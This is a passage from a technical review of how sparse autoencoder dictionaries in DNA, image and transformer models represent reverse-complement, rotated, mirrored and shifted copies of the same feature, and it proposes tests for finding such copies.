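Suppose a dictionary has separate latents for AGATAA and its reverse complement, TTATCT. To identify them as partners, we would run a sequence and its reverse complement through the model and look for latents that fire at the same place on the molecule. This comparison has three complications, which affect some models more than others.

Taking the reverse complement mirrors positions, so in a sequence of L letters, the letter at position p moves to position L + 1 − p. If AGATAA occupies positions 101 to 106 of a 1,000-letter sequence, TTATCT occupies positions 895 to 900 of the reverse complement. A model that processes DNA from left to right has the complete motif only at its last letter, which is position 106 on the original strand and position 900 on the reverse complement. Position 900 corresponds to position 101 on the original strand,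 so the two latents fire five letters apart even after we correct for the mirroring, and a strict letter-by-letter comparison would miss the pair.

A left-to-right model also has different context on each strand. At position p it has processed letters 1 to p. At the same place on the reverse complement it has processed the partners of letters L down to p, so the two activation vectors share only one base pair of input. The linear account of symmetry in activations requires a fixed matrix that converts one vector into the other at every position, and no such matrix can exist here. The relation can still hold approximately for features that depend only on a short motif, once the model has processed the whole motif.

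The developers of Evo 2, a large left-to-right DNA model, compensated for this when they trained classifiers on its activations. To predict whether a letter lay in an exon (a stretch that splicing keeps) or an intron, they gave the model the sequence leading up to that letter from each side and joined the two activation vectors. They did something similar to predict which mutations damage BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer. The best classifier that used one strand scored 0.92, and one that used both scored 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two classifiers also averaged activations over regions of different widths, so the second strand may not account for the whole gain.

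The last complication is tokenisation, which is how a model divides its input into units. *Benchmarking genomic foundation models for binary classification of gene fusion breakpoints* describes two common schemes. Evo 2 treats each letter as a token, while the Nucleotide Transformer, a family of models from InstaDeep, uses tokens of six letters. With six-letter tokens, the sequence CCAGATAAGGTC splits into CCAGAT and AAGGTC. Its reverse complement splits into GACCTT and ATCTGG, which are the reverse complements of the same two tokens in the opposite order. If we add an A to the end of the original sequence, the reverse complement starts with the tokens TGACCT and TATCTG, and neither is the reverse complement of a token from the original strand.

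Token boundaries on the two strands line up only if the sequence length is a multiple of six. The benchmark's inputs are about 10,000 letters long, and at exactly 10,000 the boundaries would be offset by four letters. Even on one strand, the motif AGATAA can start at any of six positions within a token, so a model with six-letter tokens may receive it in 12 versions instead of two. DNABERT-2, another DNA language model, uses byte-pair encoding, which builds tokens of varying length by repeatedly joining letters that often occur together. The reverse complement of one of its tokens may not be in the vocabulary, and the token boundaries usually fall in different places on the two strands.

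| Model | Context at each position | Tokens | Main obstacle to matching strands |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyenaDNA | Left side only | One letter | Different context |
| Evo 2 | Left side only | One letter | Different context |
| Nucleotide Transformer | Both sides | Six letters | Frame |
| DNABERT-2 | Both sides | Varying length | Tokens without a partner |
| Borzoi | Both sides | One letter | Mirrored positions |

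Borzoi, which predicts gene activity from DNA sequence, should therefore be the easiest of these models to test.

### What SAE studies of DNA models report

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models*, a study of HyenaDNA, comes closest to reporting strand copies. It describes a dictionary of 8,192 latents for the model's third layer. The study compared these latents with binding sites on human chromosome 14 from JASPAR, a public database of motifs, and counted a latent as active at a letter if its activation exceeded 0.15. It labelled each matching latent + or − to show which strand its sites were on, but didn't report how many + latents had a − partner.

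If the strands were scored separately, as those labels suggest, latents that recognise only one spelling can't explain why the dictionary missed many sites. One of the matched motifs belongs to the same protein class as MEF2, whose sites are close to palindromic, and a strand label means less for such a motif.

The same dictionary has latents for single letters, including one that fires on C. Reverse complementation turns every C into a G, so this latent's natural partner is one that fires on G. The study found latents for all four letters. Any such set includes these pairs, so they are not evidence that the model has learned how the strands are related.

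The Evo 2 dictionary is larger, with 32,768 latents, of which 64 are active per letter on average. In *Interpreting Evo 2*, the interpretability company Goodfire explains that it and the Arc Institute, which led the model's development, trained SAEs on several layers and chose layer 26 because its latents looked the most biologically interesting. Evo 2's training data contained 9 trillion base pairs from across all domains of life, according to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026).

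To find motifs, the team ran 1,000 human promoters through the model. For each latent, they collected the 31 letters around each place it fired and tabulated the letter frequencies at each position. They then compared the tables with known binding motifs using a program called Tomtom. By default, Tomtom tries each known motif in both orientations and reports the better match. This is sensible for identifying the protein, but latents for AGATAA and TTATCT would both match GATA1, so a list of matched proteins wouldn't show that the two latents were partners.

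The team did account for strand when they studied genes in the bacterium *E. coli*, sorting the genes by direction before averaging each latent's activation over them. Those averages can show that a latent is more active on genes in one direction, but not which other latent becomes active in its place when the direction changes.

Other studies have focused on what the latents mean:

- *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* compared Evo 2 latents with the model's raw activations on 55 tests of human genomic concepts. The latents were more interpretable on 42 of them.
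- *Decode-gLM* (2025) reports latents for more than 100 kinds of annotation in the Nucleotide Transformer. One matched a viral control sequence, although the training data were supposed to exclude viruses, and the authors traced it to contamination in reference databases.
- *Hidden State Genomics* covers SAEs for all 24 layers of a 500-million-parameter Nucleotide Transformer. Labels based on correlation with known annotations were inconsistent from layer to layer.
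- *Learning monosemantic features in multitask DNA regulatory sequence models* applies TopK SAEs to Borzoi's early convolutional layers. The authors extracted hundreds of motifs and matched them to known binding sites with the MEME Suite, the software collection that includes Tomtom.

None of the main results in these four studies concerns strands. The Borzoi dictionary would be particularly informative about them, because an early convolutional filter responds to a short sequence in one orientation, so separate latents for a motif and its reverse complement should be common there. The dictionary also contains motifs for proteins that bind RNA. Such a protein binds only RNA with the right sequence, so the reverse complement of its site matters only if the cell copies the other strand into RNA. The two latents would then have different meanings, and merging them would be a mistake.

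Dictionary size should matter too, with smaller dictionaries more likely to merge copies. *A systematic assessment of machine learning for structural variant filtering* describes a search over 31 SAE configurations for Evo 2's layer 26, with 2,048 to 32,768 latents. The study aimed to detect false reports of large mutations, but counting strand pairs across a similar range of sizes would test this prediction directly.

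### False motifs from base composition and repeats

Before we count pairs of motif latents, we need to know that the latents respond to motifs. Ali (2026), in *Causal dictionary learning reveals and validates transcription-factor binding features*, trained TopK SAEs on the Nucleotide Transformer and DNABERT-2 and matched the latents to known motifs. The usual matching procedure produced hundreds of false matches because many latents responded to repeated sequences or to GC content, the share of letters that are G or C.

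GC content can cause this. For example, the protein SP1 binds GGGCGG. In random DNA, this sequence starts at about one position in 4,096 when GC content is 50 per cent, and about one in 544 when it is 70 per cent. A latent that fires throughout GC-rich regions will therefore cover a disproportionate share of SP1 sites, even if it doesn't respond to the order of the letters.

DNA models sometimes rely on composition in this way. *The Mechanistic Invariance Test* (2026) examines HyenaDNA's response to the UP element, an AT-rich stretch that strengthens some bacterial promoters. The model scored 0.63 on the benchmark with the standard UP element, in which 89 per cent of the letters are A or T. It scored 0.62 with a random sequence of the same composition, 0.54 with a sequence that was only 56 per cent A and T, and 0.67 with one made entirely of A and T.

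Base composition is an especially difficult confound for strand symmetry. Reverse complementation swaps G with C and A with T, so it doesn't change GC content. A latent that tracks only GC content will respond about equally to both strands and look like a merged motif latent. Repeats can cause the opposite error, where latents that don't track a motif look like a pair that does. The human genome contains about a million copies of a sequence called Alu, inserted in both orientations. A dictionary could have one latent for each orientation of part of Alu, which would be a genuine strand pair. But if that part resembles a binding site, a researcher might record the latents as two versions of a protein's motif.

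Ali removed these confounds by comparing bound sites with other sequences of matched composition. He then deleted individual latent directions while the model was running and measured how its predictions changed. He tested 15 latents for each combination of model and protein (CTCF, GATA1 or REST), and 7 to 14 of each 15 affected how the model represented binding in particular cell types. Latents chosen at random or selected with scrambled binding labels had no detectable effect. So some motif latents are real, but resembling a known motif is not enough to identify them.

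### A model builder's account

Jude Stiel, who spent several months building an interpretable language model for bacterial DNA, described an informal observation relevant to strand pairs in a comment on the online forum LessWrong. The model's neurons had an activation function designed to make them sparse, so the observation concerns neurons, not SAE latents. Stiel gave no measurements.

Versions without built-in symmetry learned many features that were invariant to reverse complementation. Stiel also built versions that were equivariant by design, which trained much faster but never appeared to learn invariant features. This may be because every neuron in them has a mirror partner, so an invariant property such as GC content has to activate both partners, and neither is invariant by itself. GC content is the same on both strands, so it may also account for some of the invariant features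 in the unconstrained models.

Stiel added that paired directions were orthogonal, so comparing the angles between activations wouldn't reveal a partly learned strand symmetry. Stiel didn't know what tool would reveal one to somebody who wasn't already looking for it. For DNA we know what to look for, so we can transform the input and see which units respond.

The account also shows that a palindromic motif doesn't always give a single feature. CRP and FNR are bacterial proteins with palindromic binding motifs of 22 base pairs. Stiel had hoped to find one neuron for each motif, but instead found groups in which each neuron fired at one position in the motif. In an exact palindrome, the neuron for position 3 would fire at position 3 whichever strand the model processed, but those are positions 3 and 20 when counted from the same end of the molecule. A letter-by-letter comparison would pair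 the neuron for position 3 with the neuron for position 20, and would find 11 such pairs even though the motif reads the same on both strands.

### How to test a published dictionary

Anyone with enough computing power can look for strand pairs in the Evo 2 dictionary, which can be downloaded as *Evo 2 Layer 26 Mixed*. The simplest test uses one motif. A researcher would make three copies each of a few hundred stretches of DNA that contain neither AGATAA nor TTATCT. At the same position in each copy, they would replace six letters with AGATAA in the first, TTATCT in the second, and a scrambled sequence with the same GC content, such as ATAAGA, in the third. They would then record how strongly each latent fires at the last inserted letter and over the next ten or so. The three copies are identical before the insertion, so mirrored positions and different context can't affect the result.

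| AGATAA | TTATCT | Scrambled | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires | Silent | Silent | One half of a pair, if another latent does the reverse |
| Fires | Fires | Silent | Merged latent for both versions |
| Fires | Fires | Fires | Composition, or any change to the sequence |

Using several different scrambled sequences would make the last row more reliable, since one of them might resemble some other motif.

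Researchers can search the whole dictionary by running many natural sequences and their reverse complements through the model. They can then divide each sequence into windows of about 30 letters, take each latent's highest activation in every window, and match the windows that cover the same stretch of the molecule. This makes the comparison insensitive to most of the small offsets that come from processing a motif in opposite directions. The next step is to correlate every latent's activation on the original sequences with every latent's activation on the reverse complements. A latent that correlates best with itself is a candidate for invariance. Two latents are a candidate pair if each is the other's best match.

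The best control for composition is to complement the letters without reversing them. This turns AGATAA into TCTATT, which has the same letters as the opposite strand's sequence, TTATCT, but in a different order. A match that is equally strong under this false symmetry probably reflects composition. Complementing alone also changes which letters are neighbours, for example turning CG into GC, so it's worth adding a second control that shuffles each reverse complement while preserving the counts of each pair of neighbouring letters. Known repeats should be masked or analysed separately.

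A dictionary of 32,768 latents has about 537 million possible pairs, so even a false-match rate of one in a million would produce more than 500 spurious pairs. Candidate pairs therefore need to be confirmed on chromosomes not used in the search. A palindrome such as CACGTG is useful for calibration because it is its own reverse complement. Any difference between its activations on a sequence and on that sequence's reverse complement must come from the surrounding context.

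If a pair passes these checks, the dictionary distinguishes the two versions, but the model may still not treat them as equivalent. An untrained network also gives different activations for AGATAA and TTATCT, and an SAE trained on it might contain a latent for each. Repeating the search on a randomly initialised model would show how many pairs appear without training the model. One could test whether the trained model uses the two latents in the same way by deleting each in turn, as Ali did, and checking whether the model's predictions around AGATAA and TTATCT change by similar amounts.

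## How do image models represent rotated and mirrored patterns?

Researchers found rotated and mirrored copies of the same detectors in image models several years before they applied SAEs to these models. Most of this work concerns InceptionV1, a convolutional network from 2014 that classifies photographs. Its designers made it apply each detector at every position in an image, but they did not build in rotation or reflection. Even so, its early layers contain rotated copies of many detectors, and its middle layers contain mirrored pairs.

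### Families of neurons

*Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes groups of InceptionV1 neurons that detect different versions of one pattern. The layer mixed3b has ten curve detectors, each for a different orientation. The line detectors repeat after a rotation of 180 degrees and the hatched-texture detectors after 90 degrees, because those rotations leave the patterns unchanged.

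Other families vary by size or colour. Some neurons respond to one hue on one side of an edge and the opposite hue on the other. Rotating the image by 180 degrees swaps the two hues, and so does shifting every hue halfway round the colour wheel, so doing both restores the pattern. The pattern's stabiliser therefore contains the combination but neither change alone. With eight rotations and eight hues, for example, the family would have 32 members rather than 64.

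In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) tested whether the ten curve neurons were rotated copies of one another. They took photographs that activated one neuron, rotated them, and recorded how the others responded. Each neuron's response peaked at its preferred orientation and fell smoothly on either side, and as one neuron's response fell, the next one's rose. They also drew artificial curves of many orientations and sizes, some of which raised a neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average. Colour and brightness made little difference. In earlier layers, curve neurons also responded weakly to a curve turned by 180 degrees, but these "echoes" were gone by layer mixed3b.

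The connections between neurons have the same symmetry. An early curve detector excites the later detector for the same orientation and inhibits the one for the opposite orientation, and these weights rotate along with the detectors. Later in the network, a detector for dog heads facing left and one for dog heads facing right both feed into a detector for dog heads facing either way. This is good evidence that the network uses rotated and mirrored versions of a pattern as equivalents. The SAE studies of DNA models have not shown this for the two strands.

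Some families lack a member, and individual neurons may have slightly different connections from the rest of their family. The curve detectors leave two large gaps and some smaller ones in the range of orientations.

Olah and colleagues also found that rotated copies become less common in the middle layers, while horizontally flipped pairs become common. This is probably because short edges and curves occur at every angle in the photographs, but dogs are rarely upside down and face left about as often as right.

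### Why neurons have mirrored twins

A network's activation function restricts how it can represent a flip. Suppose that flipping the image multiplies a layer's activations by a fixed matrix, both before and after ReLU. In *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*, Bökman and Kahl (2023) explain that this matrix can only reorder the neurons and scale their activations by positive numbers. This rules out a neuron for the difference between a pattern and its mirror image, because a flip reverses the neuron's sign and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each neuron must therefore either respond equally to both versions or be paired with another neuron that responds to the mirrored pattern.

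This argument assumes that every layer is equivariant, but a network can ignore flips without meeting that condition. For example, if every image contains a feature in both orientations, the network needs to detect only one of them. To test whether trained networks meet the condition, Bökman and Kahl mirrored all the filters in a network, reordered the mirrored filters to match the originals as closely as possible, and averaged the two sets of weights. Averaging changes nothing if the network already contains the mirror image of every filter, but otherwise it blends filters that don't match, and accuracy falls.

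They trained 24 networks of each type on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and discarded the few failed runs. The table gives the output change relative to the size of the output.

| Training | Accuracy | Output change under a flip | Relative accuracy loss from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images only | 87.9% | 0.41 | 5.0% |
| Flipped images added | 90.1% | 0.28 | 4.0% |
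| Flipped images, plus a penalty if a flip changes the output | 89.2% | 0.06 | 0.2% |
| Flip symmetry built into every layer | 89.9% | 0.00 | 0.1% |

The networks trained with the penalty learned nearly the same structure that a designer would have imposed. In the first layer of one network, every filter was either symmetric or had a mirrored twin. The same kind of penalty had a similar effect on ResNet50, a larger network trained on ImageNet photographs, reducing the loss from 3.8 to 0.5 per cent.

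However, a network that ignores flips doesn't necessarily have twin filters. Four versions of ResNet50 trained without labels lost between 8 and 17 per cent, although their training included flipped images. DINO lost the most, even though flipping an image changed its output less than it changed the output of the ordinary versions trained with labels. Some of these losses may come from the matching procedure, which sometimes failed to pair filters even in networks with built-in twins.

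### Curves that no single neuron detects

The gaps in the curve family could mean that InceptionV1 doesn't represent some orientations, or that it represents them in superposition. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) tested this by training ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on five early layers. In mixed3b, the SAE covered only the branch with 5 × 5 filters, where most of the known curve detectors are. Gorton then measured how the latents responded to artificial curves like those Cammarata and colleagues used. Some latents closely matched the known curve neurons, and others responded to orientations in the gaps. The lack of a neuron for one copy of a pattern is therefore poor evidence that the model doesn't represent that copy.

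The SAE also learned separate latents for copies that shared a neuron. One neuron in mixed3b responds to curves at two very different orientations. Of the three latents most closely related to it, two responded to one orientation each and the third responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was an error and trained two more SAEs with larger sparsity penalties. As the penalty rose, the latent for both orientations became weaker and the other two became stronger. This fits the earlier calculation for pairs of copies, in which the sparsity penalty favoured one latent for each copy.

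Gorton presents these results as examples rather than a survey of the layer. Later SAEs trained on all of mixed3b showed that many features are spread across branches. Even the most specialised feature had only about 80 per cent of its positive weight in the 5 × 5 branch, so an SAE trained on that branch alone can miss features or recover them incompletely.

The number of curve detectors in the model is harder to determine, because SAEs can split a continuous range of orientations among many latents. Michaud and colleagues trained an SAE with 7,680 latents on the whole layer and found that a substantial fraction pointed in almost the same direction as their nearest neighbour. These latents could be fine divisions of a continuous feature or duplicates, which the L1 penalty does little to discourage. Michaud and colleagues left the question open, but testing the latents on an artificial curve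 rotated through different angles would help to answer it. Duplicates would respond most strongly at the same angle, while latents that divide a range would do so at slightly different angles.

### One curve or many?

In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue that the curve detectors are all parts of one feature. They use a block-sparse featurizer, which groups the dictionary's directions into blocks and limits the number of active blocks instead of the number of active latents. An active block can use all its directions without counting further against this limit, so the limit doesn't favor dividing a circle into arcs.

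Fel and colleagues gave each block 16 directions, and a single block responded to curves at every orientation. As an artificial curve turned through 360 degrees, the block's output traced a closed loop. They split this loop into components that go round once, twice and three times per turn, which accounted for 59, 18 and 12 per cent of the variance. The second component is the same for a curve and for that curve turned by 180 degrees. They suggest that neurons whose responses repeat after a half turn depend on this component, which could also explain the echoes in earlier layers.

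They conclude that the large number of SAE latents is an artefact of the method, not a property of the network. This is convincing for the exact number, which depends on dictionary size. But the network's own neurons also respond to different orientations, and the argument about ReLU gives a reason for this. The components don't settle the matter either, because ten evenly spaced neurons with identical bump-shaped responses would also trace a closed loop. The narrower the bumps, the more of the variance would be in the faster components. Separate neurons and a continuous loop can be two descriptions of the same activations. The block is easier to interpret because it has one entry for the pattern and gives the orientation as a coordinate.

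### Group crosscoders

Researchers identified the neuron families by inspecting neurons one at a time. A second paper by Gorton, *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024), partly automates this search. A crosscoder is an SAE that reconstructs several related activation vectors at once. Originally, these vectors came from different layers or models, while in a group crosscoder they come from transformed versions of one image.

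Gorton used the group of 16 rotations and 16 reflections described earlier. For an image I and a position in it, Gorton recorded the activation vector a(gI) for every transformation g, following the position as the image turned. Joining the vectors end to end gives the target for reconstruction:

x = [a(g₁I), a(g₂I), …, a(g₃₂I)]

Each vector from mixed3b has 480 numbers, so x has 15,360. The encoder receives only the 480 that come from the untransformed image:

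z = ReLU(E a(I) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁‖d₁‖ + z₂‖d₂‖ + …)

Here ‖dᵢ‖ is the length of latent i's column in the decoder. Including it in the penalty stops the crosscoder from lowering the loss by shrinking the activations and lengthening the columns. Each column has 32 blocks, one for each transformation, and each block has 480 numbers. If a latent fires on the original image, its block for a quarter turn predicts what the latent contributes to the model's activations when the image is rotated by a quarter turn.

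For training, Gorton sampled ten positions from each ImageNet photograph, favouring those with large activations. All ten lay within a circle, so they stayed away from the edges when the image rotated.

An upright F and a sideways F still activate different latents, because the encoder receives only the untransformed image. The method therefore doesn't reduce the number of copies, but it makes them easier to recognise. With only the four quarter turns, the two latents would have these blocks:

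| Latent | No turn | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright F | F at 0° | F at 90° | F at 180° | F at 270° |
| Sideways F | F at 90° | F at 180° | F at 270° | F at 0° |

The second row is the first row shifted by one place. We can therefore rotate a latent by shifting its blocks, without running the model again. In the full group, a rotation shifts the 16 unreflected blocks and the 16 reflected blocks separately.

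A reflection should swap these two sets and, within each set, keep the first block in place and reverse the order of the rest, because a clockwise turn becomes anticlockwise in a mirror. The rule printed in the paper reverses only one set. It can't be right as written, because applying a reflection twice must restore the original order and applying this rule twice doesn't. If the code follows the text, the comparisons between mirror images are unreliable, though those between rotations are unaffected.

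To measure whether two latents are copies, Gorton tries every transformation and keeps the best match:

S(i, j) = the largest value of cos(dᵢ, g dⱼ) over all g in the group

Exact copies score 1 regardless of their orientations. Gorton used these scores to map the latents with UMAP, which places similar items close together. The map showed distinct clusters, which largely matched the families earlier researchers had named by hand. The latents in one cluster, made up of divots and corners, ranged from rounded shapes to angular ones.

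Gorton reports that the latents of an ordinary SAE formed less distinct groups, but this comparison favours the crosscoder. The crosscoder's similarity score covers all 32 alignments, while the ordinary SAE's score was a single cosine between directions, which can be low even for perfect copies. The crosscoder's clearer clusters might therefore come from the score rather than the dictionary.

A fairer comparison would use a method that Gorton tried earlier and describes without giving results. This method records an ordinary SAE's latent activations on all 32 versions of many images, then reorders them in the same way. Gorton preferred the crosscoder because the lists of activations become very long.

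In a second analysis, Gorton compared the 32 blocks of a single latent with each other to estimate its direction's stabiliser, the set of transformations that leave the direction roughly unchanged. Curve latents matched themselves only after a full 360-degree turn, while a line latent also matched after 180 degrees. This agrees with the earlier count of 16 directions for an arc and eight for a line. It is probably the crosscoder's most useful result, because the method works even if the dictionary contains none of the direction's other copies.

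The evidence comes from one layer of one model, and Gorton identified the clusters mainly by looking at them. The paper gives no score for the clusters' quality and doesn't count the copies in each family. It also doesn't test whether removing a latent affects the model's output. InceptionV1 learned from mostly upright photographs, so a block for a large rotation may partly reflect how the model responds to unfamiliar images.

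### Later layers and vision transformers

SAEs have also found what look like mirrored pairs in InceptionV1's middle layers. Bozoukov (2025) trained TopK SAEs on the five layers after mixed3b in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*. In the second of these layers, one latent responded to animals facing left and another to animals facing right. Both contributed to a latent for animal faces in the next layer, much like the dog-head neurons that Olah and colleagues described. Bozoukov identified the latents from example images and feature visualisations, and didn't test whether flipping a photograph moves the activation from one latent to the other.

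Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and exchange information between all of them, have largely replaced networks like InceptionV1. *IRIS* (Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues, 2026), the most relevant study of their dictionaries, covers models from several families, including DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and MAE. Mohan and colleagues trained an SAE with 2,048 latents at each of nine depths in each model, using 256 photographs, each rotated by a random angle. They then showed the models striped patterns at 36 orientations and counted the latents whose responses favored one orientation by more than chance would explain.

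Orientation-tuned latents were most common in the early layers, as in InceptionV1. How quickly they disappeared with depth depended mainly on how the model was trained. MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images, kept the most in its deep layers, while AIMv2, which learns by predicting the next patch or word, lost them earliest.

Although the tuned latents were lost in deeper layers, a linear readout of the raw activations still explained more than 95 per cent of the variance in orientation at every depth. A deep layer can therefore encode how a pattern is rotated even if few latents in its dictionary do.

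The study doesn't show that the tuned latents are rotated copies of each other. A latent for vertical fur and one for horizontal fence rails would both count as tuned, though no rotation turns one into the other. Striped patterns also look the same after a half turn, so they can't be used to distinguish a latent for a curve from one for the same curve upside down. Training the SAEs on randomly rotated photographs may have encouraged an even spread of orientations. Some tuning also doesn't depend on learning. Mohan and colleagues examined neurons instead of latents in one CLIP model and found a smaller share of tuned neurons in its deep layers than in those of an untrained network.

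The argument about ReLU only partly applies to transformers. SAEs for transformers usually take as input the residual stream, a running vector to which each layer adds its output. No activation function acts on this vector one number at a time, so flipping an image doesn't have to reorder the vector's entries, and mirrored copies of a feature can lie along any directions. Inspecting individual entries, as researchers did with InceptionV1's neurons, could miss these copies entirely.

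The rotated and mirrored copies may also be closer together. In the vision transformer that Erdogan and Lucic tested, transforming the image changed the activations little. SAEs designed around the symmetry also improved on ordinary SAEs by less than they did in a small convolutional network. This is compatible with Mohan and colleagues' results if orientation accounts for only a small share of the variance in the activations.

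The DNA matching test would also work with photographs and their mirror images. One would compare each patch with the patch at the mirrored position in the flipped image, and look for pairs of latents that swap activations between the two images. Flips are a better starting point than rotations because a mirrored photograph is usually as natural an input for the model as the original.

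## What happens when a pattern changes position?

A pattern in a small photograph has at most eight versions under flips and quarter turns, but it can appear in hundreds of places. Translation could therefore add many more copies of the pattern to a dictionary than rotation or reflection. This depends mainly on whether each dictionary entry describes a whole input or the activations at one location.

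### Shifted copies of one edge

Sparse coding, an older relative of the SAE, learns a dictionary directly from data such as the pixels of an image. In *The Statistical Inefficiency of Sparse Coding for Images*, Bergstra, Courville and Bengio (2011) noted that most entries in such dictionaries are small edges, repeated at many positions, sizes and angles. They built an alternative that learns only one filter and fills its dictionary with shifted, rotated and stretched copies of it.

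Both kinds of dictionary were trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of 32 × 32 pixels, and the single filter took the shape of an edge. At the same reconstruction error, the single-filter dictionaries needed about half as many active entries as ordinary dictionaries of equal size. A hundred images were more than enough for the single filter to learn the edge, whereas an ordinary dictionary has to learn it separately at every position.

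The ordinary dictionaries had up to 4,000 entries, and the larger ones contained many copies of whole training images. Their disadvantage was therefore partly due to overfitting, which more data would probably reduce.

### Convolutional sparse coding

Convolutional sparse coding shares each pattern across positions only. It describes a signal s as a sum of short patterns, each convolved with a map of where the pattern occurs:

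s ≈ d₁ ∗ x₁ + d₂ ∗ x₂ + d₃ ∗ x₃ + …

Here dₘ is a pattern and xₘ is its map, which is zero almost everywhere. The convolution ∗ places a copy of the pattern at each non-zero entry of the map, scaled by that entry. If d is (1, 2, 1) and x is 3 at position 5 and zero elsewhere, the result is 3, 6, 3 starting at position 5. If the pattern moves one place to the right, the 3 in the map moves with it and the dictionary stays the same. *Optimization Methods for Convolutional Sparse Coding* (2014) credits the full algorithm to Grosse and colleagues (2007).

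Suppose 10 patterns, each eight numbers long, can start at any of 100 positions in a signal of 107 numbers. The last row of the table assumes that the training data contain 100,000 occurrences, spread evenly over patterns and positions.

| | Ordinary dictionary | Convolutional dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Entries to learn and label | 1,000 | 10 |
| Numbers to learn | 107,000 | 80 |
| Possible activations per signal | 1,000 | 1,000 |
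| Training examples per entry | 100 | 10,000 |

The convolutional code is no shorter, because the maps still have to record where each pattern occurs. But the method has less to learn, and a person has less to read.

An ordinary dictionary can use fewer than 1,000 entries if the patterns are smooth. A flat bump eight samples wide has a cosine similarity of 0.875 with a copy shifted by one sample, so one entry can cover both and miss only about 6 per cent of the variance, by the earlier calculation for merged copies. A single sharp spike is orthogonal to all its shifted copies, so merging any two of them loses half the variance.

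Convolutional dictionaries can also contain shifted duplicates. A six-sample pattern fits into an eight-sample window in three positions, and shifting it within the window while shifting its map equally in the opposite direction leaves the signal unchanged. Stride, the spacing between allowed pattern positions, causes a similar problem. *Kernel Heterogeneity Improves Sparseness of Natural Images Representations* (2023) mentions strides as an option in convolutional dictionaries. With a stride of four, a pattern can start only at every fourth position, so the 10 patterns might need up to 40 entries to cover every position.

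### One SAE for every location

A layer of a convolutional network produces a grid of activation vectors, one for each location in the image. Gorton sampled ten of these vectors from every training image, shuffled them, and trained a single SAE on them, so the SAE received no information about location. Applying this SAE across the whole grid is a convolution with a one-cell window. If a curve moves by exactly one cell, its activation vector moves to the next cell unchanged, and the same latent fires there. The curve latents in InceptionV1, which came in many orientations, therefore didn't need a copy for each position.

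The argument is exact only for shifts by whole cells. If a layer has one cell for every eight pixels in each direction, a curve can fall at 64 different offsets within a cell, and may produce different activations at different offsets. Vision transformers commonly use patches of 16 × 16 pixels, which gives 256 offsets, and an edge that crosses a patch boundary reaches the model in two pieces. Tokenisation has the same effect on sequences. For example, a DNA motif can start at any of six positions within a six-letter token.

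Borders also break the symmetry. Convolutional networks usually treat the area outside the image as zeros, so a pattern near the edge has unusual surroundings. The affected zone widens with depth because each layer takes in a larger part of the image than the one before.

### How position enters a transformer

Attention does not account for token order on its own, so transformers need a separate encoding of position. Absolute encoding learns a vector for each position and adds it to the vector of the token at that position at the input. Rotary encoding rotates the vectors that each attention layer compares, by angles proportional to their positions, and adds nothing to the token's vector. Position then affects the comparison only through the distance between the tokens.

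With absolute encoding, the activation vector for concept i at position p starts as roughly dᵢ + eₚ, where eₚ is the position's vector. An SAE for 10 concepts at 100 positions could have 110 latents, one for each concept and each position, with two active at a time, or 1,000 latents, one for each combination, with one active at a time. The sparsity penalty favours the combinations because, as Jin and colleagues showed, one mixed latent incurs a smaller penalty than two separate ones, but a limited dictionary size favours separate latents because each combination is much rarer than the concept or the position alone.

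In *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs*, Chughtai and Lau (2024) examined a case where dictionary size should have the most influence on the features found. They studied the input to the first layer of GPT-2 small, where each activation vector is exactly the sum of a token vector and a position vector. The model's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens and the SAE was trained on texts of 128 tokens, so there are more than six million combinations of token and position, but the dictionary has only 24,576 latents. They tested the combinations and found about 50 latents that tracked position, almost completely separate from the latents for tokens. The first few positions had their own latents, while later positions shared them because neighbouring position vectors are very similar.

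Past position 128, the SAE's reconstructions became much worse and token latents began to misfire. For example, a latent for arrows such as "->" fired on the word fragment "leep". The latents that fire on a token can therefore change when the token moves, even though the dictionary has no separate copies of them for each position. Chughtai and Lau report that SAEs for Pythia, a family of language models with rotary encoding, don't seem to have this problem.

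### Row and column latents in vision transformers

The most detailed measurements for images come from Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026), in *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*. They compared four vision transformers that use absolute encoding with four that use rotary encoding. For each absolute model, they trained a TopK SAE with 3,840 latents on the activations entering the third of 12 blocks. Each image had 14 × 14 patches, and for each of these 196 positions they selected the latent most specific to its row and the one most specific to its column.

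Many positions shared the same latents, so this procedure selected only 18 to 24 latents per model. In the main model, it selected ten for rows and ten for columns, and nine in each group covered a band one or two patches wide. Coding rows and columns separately requires fewer latents than coding each patch, since even one latent for every row and every column would total only 28, compared with 196 for one per patch.

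Mannes and colleagues then tested whether the model depends on these latents. When they set all 20 to zero, a probe identified a patch's exact position 23 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent after they removed 20 random latents. Removing only the row latents damaged the row information but left the column information almost intact.

In the most informative test, the researchers exchanged the latents' activations between patches. Using activations from the same position in another image lowered classification accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points. Using those from a different position in the same image lowered it by 24 to 31 points more, so the model evidently uses the position that these latents encode. But the latents don't contain all of the model's position information. When the researchers restored the part of the model's activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct,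 the probe's accuracy rose to between 57 and 93 per cent, even with the latents still at zero.

They found no comparable latents in the rotary models. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because passing one rotary model's activations through its SAE noticeably changed their spatial structure even with no latents removed. The rotary models did represent absolute position, using the image's border. Partway through these models, probes for row and column were 95 to 100 per cent accurate on border patches but only 14 to 56 per cent accurate in the interior. Rotary encoding depends only on distances between patches, but the edge of the image provides a fixed reference point.

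### Position in text

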